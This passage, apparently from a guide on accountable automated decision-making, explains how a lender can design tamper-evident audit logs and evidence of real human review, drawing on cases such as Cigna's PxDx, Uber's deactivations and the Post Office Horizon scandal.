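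Brandes looked at actual records of decisions, though in a different field. EU law requires online platforms to explain why they restrict content or accounts, and the platforms submit these explanations to a public database. Of 25 statements, each from a different platform, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule cited. A language model assessed the statements and Brandes checked its work. The sample is small, and the platforms may keep fuller records internally, but the law specifically required these explanations.

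Even a log with well-designed fields can miss whole events. In 2025, it emerged that a major vendor's AI assistant had left some actions out of its audit log. A missing entry is harder to notice than a blank field because there is no incomplete record to find. The lender can test for missing entries by sending a known number of test applications through each server, having officers decide some of them, and checking that every expected entry appears.

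## Record human interventions so that they show real review

The entry for the refused loan has an answer in every field and shows that Officer 9 had the case open for a little over six minutes. The officer may have spent that time reading payslips or talking on the phone. Logging software records clicks, which don't directly show whether a reviewer was paying attention. But the lender can choose fields that make a careless review easier to spot, and it can test its reviewers as well as collect their signatures.

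### Five kinds of intervention

The log should show whether a person intervened before, during or after the system's action. A manager who approves a payment beforehand can prevent a mistake that a colleague inspecting the payment the next day could only find.

The record of every intervention needs the same details as Officer 9's entry (the material shown, times, decision and reason), plus the authority of the person who intervened. The table lists what else to record.

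| Intervention | Lending example | What else the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A manager confirms a large payment | The exact action proposed, and the time it took place |
| Approval on escalation | An officer decides a case that the system referred | The rule that caused the referral, the wait, and any recommendation the officer saw |
| Interruption | An operator pauses automatic approvals | When the fault began, when someone noticed it and when each server stopped |
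| Takeover | Officers decide every application during the pause | When the takeover began and ended, and which cases were half finished |
| Later inspection | A checker rereads some of yesterday's approvals | How the checker chose the cases, and what happened to any that were wrong |

The authority field is easy to get wrong. If the log gives only a name and the staff list changes in January, an auditor in March can't tell whether Officer 9 was senior enough to make a decision in November. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a fixed record of the user's role, permitted data and permitted tools to every task. The lender could likewise copy the officer's role and limits into each decision entry. The design also distinguishes findings an analyst has acknowledged from those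 an analyst has accepted. A single "OK" button doesn't record that difference, so a click that meant "I have seen this" may later count as "I agree".

When an action needs prior approval, the log should prove that the system waited for it. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform where a risky action enters a stored "pending approval" state and cannot run until a person confirms it, even if the software restarts in the meantime. The platform also has a second language model criticise some of the agent's plans, so an entry that reads only "approved" could refer to a person or to another model. The log has to record which one approved the action.

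A log needs several timestamps for each interruption because a stop can come late or fail to work. In the 1,000 simulated trials reported in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, software that supervised an AI system's actions reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22% when conditions changed. An investigator who knew only that a stop function existed would not know that unsafe continuation still occurred.

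When staff inspect answers only after they are sent, the sample must be large enough to reveal problems. A chatbot that Paul and Nandy audited answered 12,000 queries a day without prior review, and staff checked 50 of them, or 0.4%. Under their framework, this was far too few to detect a 5% change in quality. The number of checks matters more than the percentage, though. If 5% of answers are bad, 50 random checks have about a 92% chance of finding at least one, whether the chatbot gives 1,200 answers a day or 12,000. Estimating that 5% rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 290 checks.

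### Why a recorded approval does not prove review

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a claims system at the health insurer Cigna. The system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted grounds for each test or treatment. If it isn't, a company doctor signs the denial. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 claims took 10 seconds.

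Each denial counted as a doctor's decision, so a log with only the reviewer, date and outcome would have shown 300,000 medical reviews. The timings revealed the problem, and simple totals could have too. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A person doing nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 days would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller reply, Cigna put the number at about 50 and said that the checks happen after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. The company also said that PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, matches codes without AI or algorithms, and leaves mismatches for medical directors to review.

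Much of this is compatible with the reporting. If the 94% held in 2022, the 300,000 denials would be the remaining 6% of 5 million claims. A doctor may have little to add when software compares two codes. In that case, the accurate record is "denied automatically under list version 8", which lets the patient see what to dispute. Cigna gave no other figure in its fuller reply for the time its doctors spent, and nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

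Such quick sign-off also removes a natural limit on policy changes. In 2014, Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after estimating that it would then turn down 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid. Reviewing those claims would take 1,780 hours at six minutes each, but only about six hours at 1.2 seconds each.

Patients sued, partly because their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna answered that its doctors did decide, using the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), rejected Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. On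 a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The same order shows that the outcome of a case can depend on who holds the records. Three patients lost the PxDx parts of their case because a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and that no such letters existed for them. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the system, but had no evidence. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. The two sides were still taking testimony and proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action.

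### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

A slow review can fail too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. In the main set of 40 cases, 12 had deliberately wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% and 46% of the time.

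*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment in which explanations did little to solve the problem. In it, 457 American clinicians read short patient histories, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Those predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When clinicians also saw which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

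Training may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. Those who saw error-free advice from a language model scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73%.

All three experiments included far more errors than a good tool would make, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful. But someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one, so the errors that a better model still makes could be harder to catch.

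The lender can measure this influence by having officers enter a provisional decision before they see the tool's recommendation, then confirm or change that decision afterward. The log keeps both decisions and their times. If officers often abandon a correct decision after seeing a wrong recommendation, the lender has direct evidence that they defer to the tool. A random sample of cases is probably enough, which limits the time the extra step takes.

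### What a typed reason is worth

Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors about allergies or dangerous combinations of drugs, and often has a field where they must give a reason for overriding a warning. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) compared these reasons with patients' records in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* In 121 overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, the prescriber had said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the researchers found monitoring recorded in only 43. Some of the other prescribers may have monitored the patient without writing it down, but an auditor who relied on the reason field would have counted all 121 patients as monitored.

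A list of ready-made reasons makes this worse, because officers soon get used to picking whichever is quickest to select. The lender should ask for at least one fact from the case, as in Officer 9's entry, because "affordability" alone fits almost any refusal. If the officer promises a later step in the reason, such as a phone call to the employer, the software should open a task and link its result to the entry.

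Even a specific reason may be weak evidence of how an officer reached a decision, because the officer can accept the tool's recommendation first and then search the file for a fact that supports it.

### What an override rate can and cannot say

Override counts, which organisations often use to show that their reviewers are independent, can mislead because they don't show whether the overrides were appropriate. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014), another study of prescribing software, examined 157,483 warnings. Prescribers overrode 78% of those about doses for patients with kidney problems and 77% of those about allergies. In a sample that the researchers judged, only 12% of the kidney overrides were appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides.

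Suppose the lender adds a tool that recommends approval or refusal for each of the 2,400 applications that reach its officers every day. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $o$ the share that officers override and $q$ the share of overrides that are right. The officers then catch this share of the tool's errors:

$$\frac{o \times q}{e} \le \frac{o}{e}.$$

If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, it makes 240 errors a day. Officers who override 2% of its recommendations change 48 a day, so they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is right. If only half are right, they correct 24 errors and turn 24 good recommendations into bad decisions. The lender still makes 240 wrong decisions a day, though some of them affect different people.

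A low override rate can prove that review is failing if the lender knows the tool's error rate, but a high rate can't prove that review works, because officers who override 10% of recommendations might catch every error or none. A low rate can also be appropriate when the tool rarely errs. If it errs in only 1% of cases, officers who override 2% of its recommendations must be wrong in at least half of those overrides. A drop in the rate after a model upgrade could mean that the model improved or that officers stopped checking.

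The error rate is hard to find from ordinary records, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Appeals provide a little evidence. A later ProPublica article reports a congressional committee chair's observation about a different part of Cigna's business, requests for approval before treatment under its Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five denials, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. If a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong, at least 16% of all the denials were wrong, even if every denial that wasn't appealed was correct. The true figure could be much higher, but the 80% rate shouldn't be applied to all denials, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

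### Plant cases with known answers

A better measure is to give officers cases whose right answer the lender already knows. Airports test their staff in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The lender could take an old application, attach a recommendation that plainly contradicts the payslips and put it in an officer's queue. It should also plant correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who overrides everything would pass every test.

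Suppose each of the lender's 30 officers receives 30 planted errors and 30 correct recommendations over a year. If the team catches 180 of the 900 errors, its catch rate is 20%, plus or minus about three percentage points. At six minutes each, the 1,800 test cases take 180 hours, or 0.3% of the team's working year. Individual results are much less precise. An officer who catches 6 of 30 errors could have a true rate from about 8% to 39%, so the lender should not rank officers by their scores.

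The lender has to be certain of the right answer in each test, so the errors it uses tend to be obvious. Officers are probably better at catching these than subtle ones, so the catch rate is likely to overstate how well they review real cases. The rate is also less useful if officers can recognise a test, for example from an old date on a payslip.

The software must stop a test case before it produces a letter, a payment or a report to a credit agency. The list of test cases should be separate from the log officers can see, and the lender has to exclude test cases from its figures on real applicants. Officers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

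### When a human decision counts as automated in law

Evidence of real review can also determine which legal rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. If the lender's officers merely confirm what the tool recommends, its refusals may fall under Article 22 even if the log names the officers.

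Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The guidelines warn organisations against fabricating human involvement to escape Article 22, and call on them to record in their impact assessments how far people are involved and at what stage.

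The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced a legal test of "meaningful human involvement", which the ICO's draft guidance applies. The Act requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. A lender whose officers see little besides a score will find the test harder to pass. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

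The log can supply evidence for most elements of real review. The reviewing officer's role and limits show authority, and training records help to show competence. The documents the officer opened show which data they could have considered. Test results show whether the officer's involvement makes any difference to the outcome, which a list of approvals can't show.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 that Uber had not shown its human review of fraud signals to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Drivers had lost access to the app after Uber accused them of fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber claimed that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each signal by hand. The summary also notes that there were no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to block them permanently.

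The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports the conclusion that the deactivations were based solely on automated decision-making. Fountain Court Chambers in London, where a barrister who assisted the drivers practises, adds that the appeal judges overturned the lower court on human review. They also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions, according to Eurofound, an EU agency. Six months later, a court ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

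Uber lost because it could not show that anyone in Kraków had read the files, but the ruling does not prove that nobody did. Log entries naming the investigator, the material they opened and the drivers they cleared might have supported Uber's account or confirmed the drivers' suspicions. Better records would not help with decisions that nobody reviews. In a 2026 collective claim, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, and that both practices breach Article 22.

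### When the log shifts blame to the reviewer

Detailed records of reviewers can also do harm. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some workers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, and so protect the system and the company behind it. A log with a named reviewer for every decision makes it easier to misplace blame in this way. The refusal entry names Officer 9, but an investigator who reads only that entry won't learn that a manager had let the queue double.

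This is a serious objection, and it is better to keep the names and also record the conditions of each review. Without the names, the lender could not tell a careless officer from an overloaded team, and applicants would have less chance of a proper explanation. The software can add to each entry the number of cases waiting, the number the officer has already decided that day and any time target. A manager's decision to keep approvals running with too few staff should have its own entry, with the manager's name and reason.

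Officers also need an alternative to approving or refusing. An option such as "I could not review this properly" would return the case to the queue and notify someone with the power to add staff or pause the system. Officers will go back to clicking "approve" if the lender punishes them for using this option, so the lender should record how often they use it and what managers do in response.

Such records help only if someone consults them. The patients in the Cigna case sued the company, not its doctors, so the person who signs a decision is not necessarily the one held legally responsible. Public blame is harder to control. ProPublica named the former executive who had developed PxDx, but it also named several doctors whose totals appeared in an internal spreadsheet.

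### When the log becomes staff surveillance

Recording when a reviewer opens and closes each case also shows how fast the reviewer works. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx claims. The scorecards may have encouraged hurried reviews, which the same data could have exposed. Chappidi and colleagues found that employees resist imposed record-keeping, and this use of the data makes their resistance easier to understand.

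Surveillance also makes review times less reliable as evidence. If officers know that the lender looks for reviews shorter than three minutes, they can leave a case open while they do something else. A very short time will still show that nobody read the file, but a longer one will be weaker evidence of a real review.

The lender can reduce both problems by recording only events in the case, such as opening a payslip or entering a decision. It doesn't need keystrokes or webcam images. Managers could see the team's timings, but see an individual's only if there is a complaint or the officer exceeds a limit that staff know in advance. An officer who spends six minutes on each case decides about ten an hour, so a limit of 30 an hour would catch extreme haste without penalising someone who is merely quick. The lender should also rule out using the timings to set pay, and let officers see and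 correct the record of their own work.

Under these limits, a team average can hide an officer who never opens a file but stays below 30 cases an hour. Planted cases would probably reveal that officer eventually, and they require far less monitoring than recording how each employee spends every minute.

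## Make timestamps and entries trustworthy

Review times are only as reliable as the clocks that stamp the entries. Officer 9 opened the loan application at 15:31:40 and refused it at 15:37:52. Suppose the office's internet connection had failed at that moment, so that the log server received the refusal at 15:41:10 and wrote it to disk a second later. If the log kept only the storage time, the officer would appear to have spent nine and a half minutes on the case instead of six.

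The lender should therefore record when an event happened and when the log server received it, in separate fields. Similarly, for trading data, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) list separate times for a trade, the receipt of the report about it and its publication. A gap between two times can be evidence. If the entry for a November review reached the server in March, a week after the applicant complained, an auditor would want to know why.

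### How clocks drift

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal, whose rate changes with temperature and age. A crystal that runs fast by 20 parts per million, a common error, gains 1.7 seconds a day.

To correct this drift, a server regularly requests the time from a reference clock over the network. The reply is slightly old when it arrives, so the server has to estimate the delay. Suppose it sends a request at 14:00:00.000 by its own clock and gets the reply at 14:00:00.060, and the reply gives the time as 14:00:00.230. If the message took equally long in each direction, the server's clock read 14:00:00.030 when the reference clock read 14:00:00.230, so it is 200 milliseconds slow. If nearly all the delay was in one direction, the estimate could be wrong by up to 30 milliseconds.

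Setting a fast clock back can give a later event an earlier timestamp than the event before it. Software often avoids this by slowing the clock slightly until it is right.

EU trading rules offer a benchmark for accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) has governed trading firms' clocks since 2 March 2026. It limits how far they may differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference:

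| Activity | Largest permitted difference from UTC |
|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
| Running a trading venue whose system takes more than 1 millisecond to process an order | 1 millisecond |
| Running a faster trading venue | 100 microseconds |
| Trading by voice, or answering requests for a price in person | 1 second |

The crystal that gains 1.7 seconds a day would exceed the strictest limit five seconds after being perfectly corrected. The loosest limit applies to trades that people handle, because few of them fall within the same second and recording them takes time. A one-second limit would suit the lender's officers for the same reason. A tighter limit is useful for the automated system, mainly because investigators may have to compare entries from several servers.

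The lender should also copy the regulation's documentation rule. Trading firms must identify the exact point at which their system applies a timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review their arrangements at least once a year. If a software update moved the lender's timestamp from the officer's click to the server's receipt, every review would seem longer even though nobody had changed how they worked.

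### When timestamps cannot settle the order

Suppose the clocks on the lender's servers can be up to 400 milliseconds apart. The policy server stamps the switch to version 42 at 14:02:00.000, and a lending server stamps a decision at 14:02:00.200. The decision seems to have come second. But if the lending server's clock is 400 milliseconds ahead, the decision came 200 milliseconds before the switch, and if the clock is 400 milliseconds behind, it came 600 milliseconds after. Timestamps from different servers establish the order of two events only when

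$$|t_1 - t_2| > \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible difference between the clocks. If each clock may be a second away from UTC, as in voice trading, $\varepsilon$ is two seconds.

The policy version in the decision record shows which rule the server applied, even when the timestamps can't. If the record lists version 42, the server applied the cut-off of 700, whichever event came first. This depends on the label matching the rule. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that calculates a hash of the policy from the same text that it runs, so another program can't attach a different policy's label to the decision.

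The version shows which rule the server applied, but not whether it was the right one. Under the lender's transition rule, that depends on whether the application arrived before 14:02:00, so the transition rule should specify which clock determines arrival time. Few applicants will be affected, because the doubtful period lasts only 0.8 seconds, 400 milliseconds on either side of the switch. If an application arrives every three seconds and one applicant in twenty scores from 680 to 699, about one policy change in 75 would leave an applicant's treatment in doubt.

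### Build a hash chain

Accurate times and version labels are of little use if someone can quietly alter them later. A *hash chain* makes alterations easier to detect by calculating each entry's hash from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the entry's hash is

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues built, $H$ is a standard function called SHA-256, and the first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" because it has no predecessor.

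The lender's three entries would form the chain below. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, and a real log would have other entries between these three.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-311 | Cut-off rises from 680 to 700 | GENESIS | 3f9a |
| D-7204 | Score 690; refer to an officer | 3f9a | b81c |
| D-7391 | Officer 9 refuses the loan | b81c | 07de |

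Suppose an administrator changes the score in D-7204 from 690 to 650, so that the applicant seems to have needed an officer's decision under either cut-off. An auditor checks the log by recalculating every hash from the beginning. P-311 still gives 3f9a, but the altered D-7204 gives c44e instead of b81c, so the auditor knows something is wrong.

The administrator could store c44e as the new hash of D-7204. The break would then move to D-7391, which still lists b81c as the previous hash. Correcting that value would change the hash of D-7391 and break the link to the next entry, and so on to the end of the log.

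After 85 working days, the lender's log would hold about a million later entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that takes a median of 48 microseconds to record an event and add it to a chain. At that speed, a program could rebuild the million entries in under a minute, and the new chain would pass every internal check. A hash chain alone therefore protects against someone who can change a few entries, but not against someone who controls the whole log.

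The chain also fails to protect the end of the log. In a test reported in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for identifying and monitoring AI agents, the check caught every altered entry but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Ojewale and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that replaying the chain can confirm nobody has truncated the log. The administrator would have to delete everything since November to remove that month's refusal this way in March, and somebody would surely notice. Deleting the last ten minutes after a mistake is much more plausible.

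### Add signatures, Merkle trees and an outside anchor

The logging software can also digitally sign every entry with a private key, as the approval system does for policy bundles. An administrator without that key can recalculate the hashes but can't forge the signatures. The auditor has to obtain the public key independently. Otherwise, a forger could sign a false log with a new key and store the matching public key beside it.

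Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on a four-level scale of protection, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected logs. They reason that outsiders can verify signed entries without relying on the original system. This ranking overrates a log that a lender signs itself, because the lender holds the key and can sign an altered version at any time.

A *Merkle tree* condenses a batch of entries into one hash. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the *root*, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. The lender logs about 12,000 entries a day, 9,600 for automated decisions and 2,400 for officers' decisions. To prove that D-7204 was among them, it needs only that entry and 14 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. These hashes take up 448 bytes and contain no readable information about other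 applicants.

*Anchoring* means storing a copy of the root outside the lender's control, such as with an auditor, with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single organisation can rewrite). If the lender later alters an entry from 12 November, the root computed from the log will no longer match the stored copy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. One of their attacks was a *fork*, in which the log's owner keeps two versions and shows a different one to each investigator.

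| Protection | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, Merkle trees and anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last event because there was no later event to reveal them. The high scores without anchoring are less reassuring than they look, because a single edit is easy to detect. An insider who rebuilt the chain and the trees would create a second consistent history, called a fork, and only anchoring detected forks.

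The insider can still rewrite any entries the lender has not yet anchored. If the lender makes one deposit a day, that could be a whole day's decisions. Depositing after every 100 entries would shorten the gap to about four minutes. Based on Bindschaedler and colleagues' figures, this would cost roughly $830 a day on the main Ethereum blockchain, or 28 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it, though fees vary a lot.

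The researchers consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. A timestamping service or regular deposits with the lender's auditor may be simpler, but they did not test these alternatives. Whoever receives the roots should also expect them on a schedule and ask about any late ones, since a lender that wanted to rewrite entries could delay the deposit.

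### False entries in an intact chain

Anchoring shows that an entry has not changed since the deposit, but the entry may have been false from the start. If a colleague decides a case on Officer 9's unlocked computer, the log will preserve Officer 9's name, and if the clock is wrong, it will preserve the wrong time. Beshane's prototype records the times, user names and model names that other programs send it, without verifying them. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Once an intruder controls the server, their system protects the earlier entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

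The recorder also can't log an action that bypasses it. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omission, because an action that never received a number leaves no gap in the sequence.

The lender can catch some of these problems by comparing its log with records that other people keep, such as its bank's list of loans paid out and the letters applicants received. A payment with no matching approval suggests a missing entry, which no check of the chain would have found.

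### When an entry counts as saved

A crash can also lose entries. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and copies it to disk a little later. Suppose the lender's system approves a loan and sends the payment without waiting for the log entry to reach the disk. If the server loses power before the entry is saved, the payment has gone out but the log has no record of the decision.

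Software that reports a decision before saving the evidence can't guarantee that the evidence will survive a crash. Beshane argues in the August 2026 paper that no amount of cryptography removes this problem. An earlier version of Beshane's system was meant to create its proofs in the background, and Beshane admits in the paper that the released software did not reproduce the performance claimed for that version.

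The rebuilt prototype returns a signed receipt with each decision. In its *buffered* mode, it responds without waiting for the disk, and the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. In its two *synchronised* modes, it forces the data to disk before issuing a receipt marked as durable. If saving fails, the prototype stops instead of moving on to the next number and leaving a gap. Anyone who holds a receipt can later challenge the system's operator to produce the matching entry.

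The lender could have its payment software refuse to pay out any loan without a durable receipt. The system should write a second entry once the payment has gone through, because a crash between saving the approval and paying would leave an entry for a payment that never happened. If an approval has no second entry, staff should check with the bank before they try again.

"Durable" here means only that the entry should survive a crash of that one machine, provided the disk works as its maker describes. A fire could still destroy the entry, so the lender also needs a copy somewhere else.

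### What the protection costs

Waiting for the disk causes by far the largest delay in Beshane's measurements. With four workers, the median time per request rose from 141.9 microseconds in buffered mode to 16.0 milliseconds in the synchronised modes, and capacity fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. Extra workers did not raise that capacity, because the prototype saves entries one at a time to keep them in order. They only made requests wait longer, from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

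The lender makes one automated decision every three seconds, so even the slow modes have about 700 times the capacity it needs. It should therefore wait for each entry to be saved to disk. A system that makes thousands of decisions a second would have to save entries in groups or accept that a crash may lose some.

The cryptography itself takes little time. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), a test of layered controls on AI agents, creating a signature took a median of 23 microseconds. The published measurements in the table cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

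| Source | What the time covers | Time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI | Making one signature; checking one | Median 0.023 ms; 0.067 ms | 1,000 trials on Apple hardware |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording, chaining and batching one event | Median 0.048 ms | 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events on one Apple computer |
| Beshane | Policy check and signed record, buffered | Median 0.142 ms | Apple M4 Pro, four workers, 2,048-byte prompts |
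| Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) | All checks on a request with one tool call | Average 0.174 ms | 5,000 runs on one laptop |
| Nian and colleagues | Intercepting one AI agent's action, including a network round trip and a policy check | Median 8.3 ms | 1,000 consecutive actions through the Aegis tool |
| Beshane | Policy check and signed record, synchronised | Median 16.0 ms | As for buffered mode |

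Aegis took at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of actions, which is short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that Nian and colleagues give for a language model's response.

A tool that also blocks actions can stop harmless ones, which can cause much more delay than the time it adds to each action. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, the lender would hold up about 115 of its 9,600 applications a day, while adding 8.3 milliseconds to every application would take only 80 seconds in total.

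### The Post Office Horizon case

From 1999, the British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran its branches responsible for shortfalls that Horizon reported, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts relied on Horizon's records and wrongly convicted hundreds of people.

In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Fujitsu kept logs of its most powerful user accounts only from 2009, and until July 2015 those logs showed when someone had logged on or off but not what they had done in between.

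A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept treating the system's data as accurate.

An anchored hash chain would have exposed changes to old transactions, but not a new transaction that Fujitsu's staff inserted under someone else's name. It also would not have corrected a false shortfall caused by a software fault, and might have made that shortfall look more convincing in court.

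The law made such figures hard to challenge. Harris (2025) explains in *The use of computer evidence in court* that, before 2000, the use of computer evidence depended on whether the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence that a subpostmaster would have needed to rebut this presumption.

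The government began to reconsider the rule in January 2025 with the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that closed that April. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that both the old rule and the presumption are outdated. It pointed out that investigators now use systems whose outputs are inherently uncertain, such as biometric identification and AI-written witness statements. The call for evidence did not change the law. The presumption is part of the common law, so it stands until Parliament or the courts replace it.

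Restoring the old rule might not be enough. In the 1990s, while that rule was in force, some branches used an earlier accounting program called Capture. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (June 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

If the lender accuses an applicant or an officer of fraud based on its log, it should produce the system's fault reports, the clock checks and a list of everyone who could alter the log, without waiting for the accused to ask. It should not rely on a presumption that the log is reliable.

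## Keep the records and give access to them

Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Officer 9 refused the loan on 12 November 2026. If those rules already applied, the lender could delete its log entries on the refusal after 12 May 2027. If it did, an applicant who complained in June would have no log entries to examine.

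Both articles start to apply to systems like the lender's in December 2027. Robinson (2026) points out in *When the agent becomes a witness* that the postponement changed nothing for litigation, where companies already have to preserve evidence.

Six months is only a default, and other EU or national law can override it. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, often for several years. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation much longer than the six-month default for logs, for ten years after they put the system on the market. An auditor in 2033 might therefore be able to read how the scoring system was meant to work but have no logs showing what it did to any applicant.

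### Count back from the last possible claim

A retention period should depend on how long people have to bring a claim. In Germany, for example, most civil claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the facts. The applicant learned of the refusal in November 2026, so the deadline would be 31 December 2029. A claim filed on the last day may take weeks to reach the lender, which therefore needs a margin. If $L$ is the legal minimum, $C$ the time until the last claim and $s$ the margin, the lender should keep the record for

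$$\max(L,\ C + s).$$

With a minimum of 6 months, 37.6 months until the deadline and a margin of 3 months, that comes to about 41 months.

A lender that keeps records only as long as the law requires can lose its evidence while applicants can still sue. US rules require creditors to keep most consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome, but an applicant has five years to sue for discrimination. Firms may also lack retention rules written for AI. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that the two main US securities regulators have set no retention periods for AI records, so firms have to work out what older rules require. The article draws on a panel assembled by Red Oak, a technology firm with an interest in the subject.

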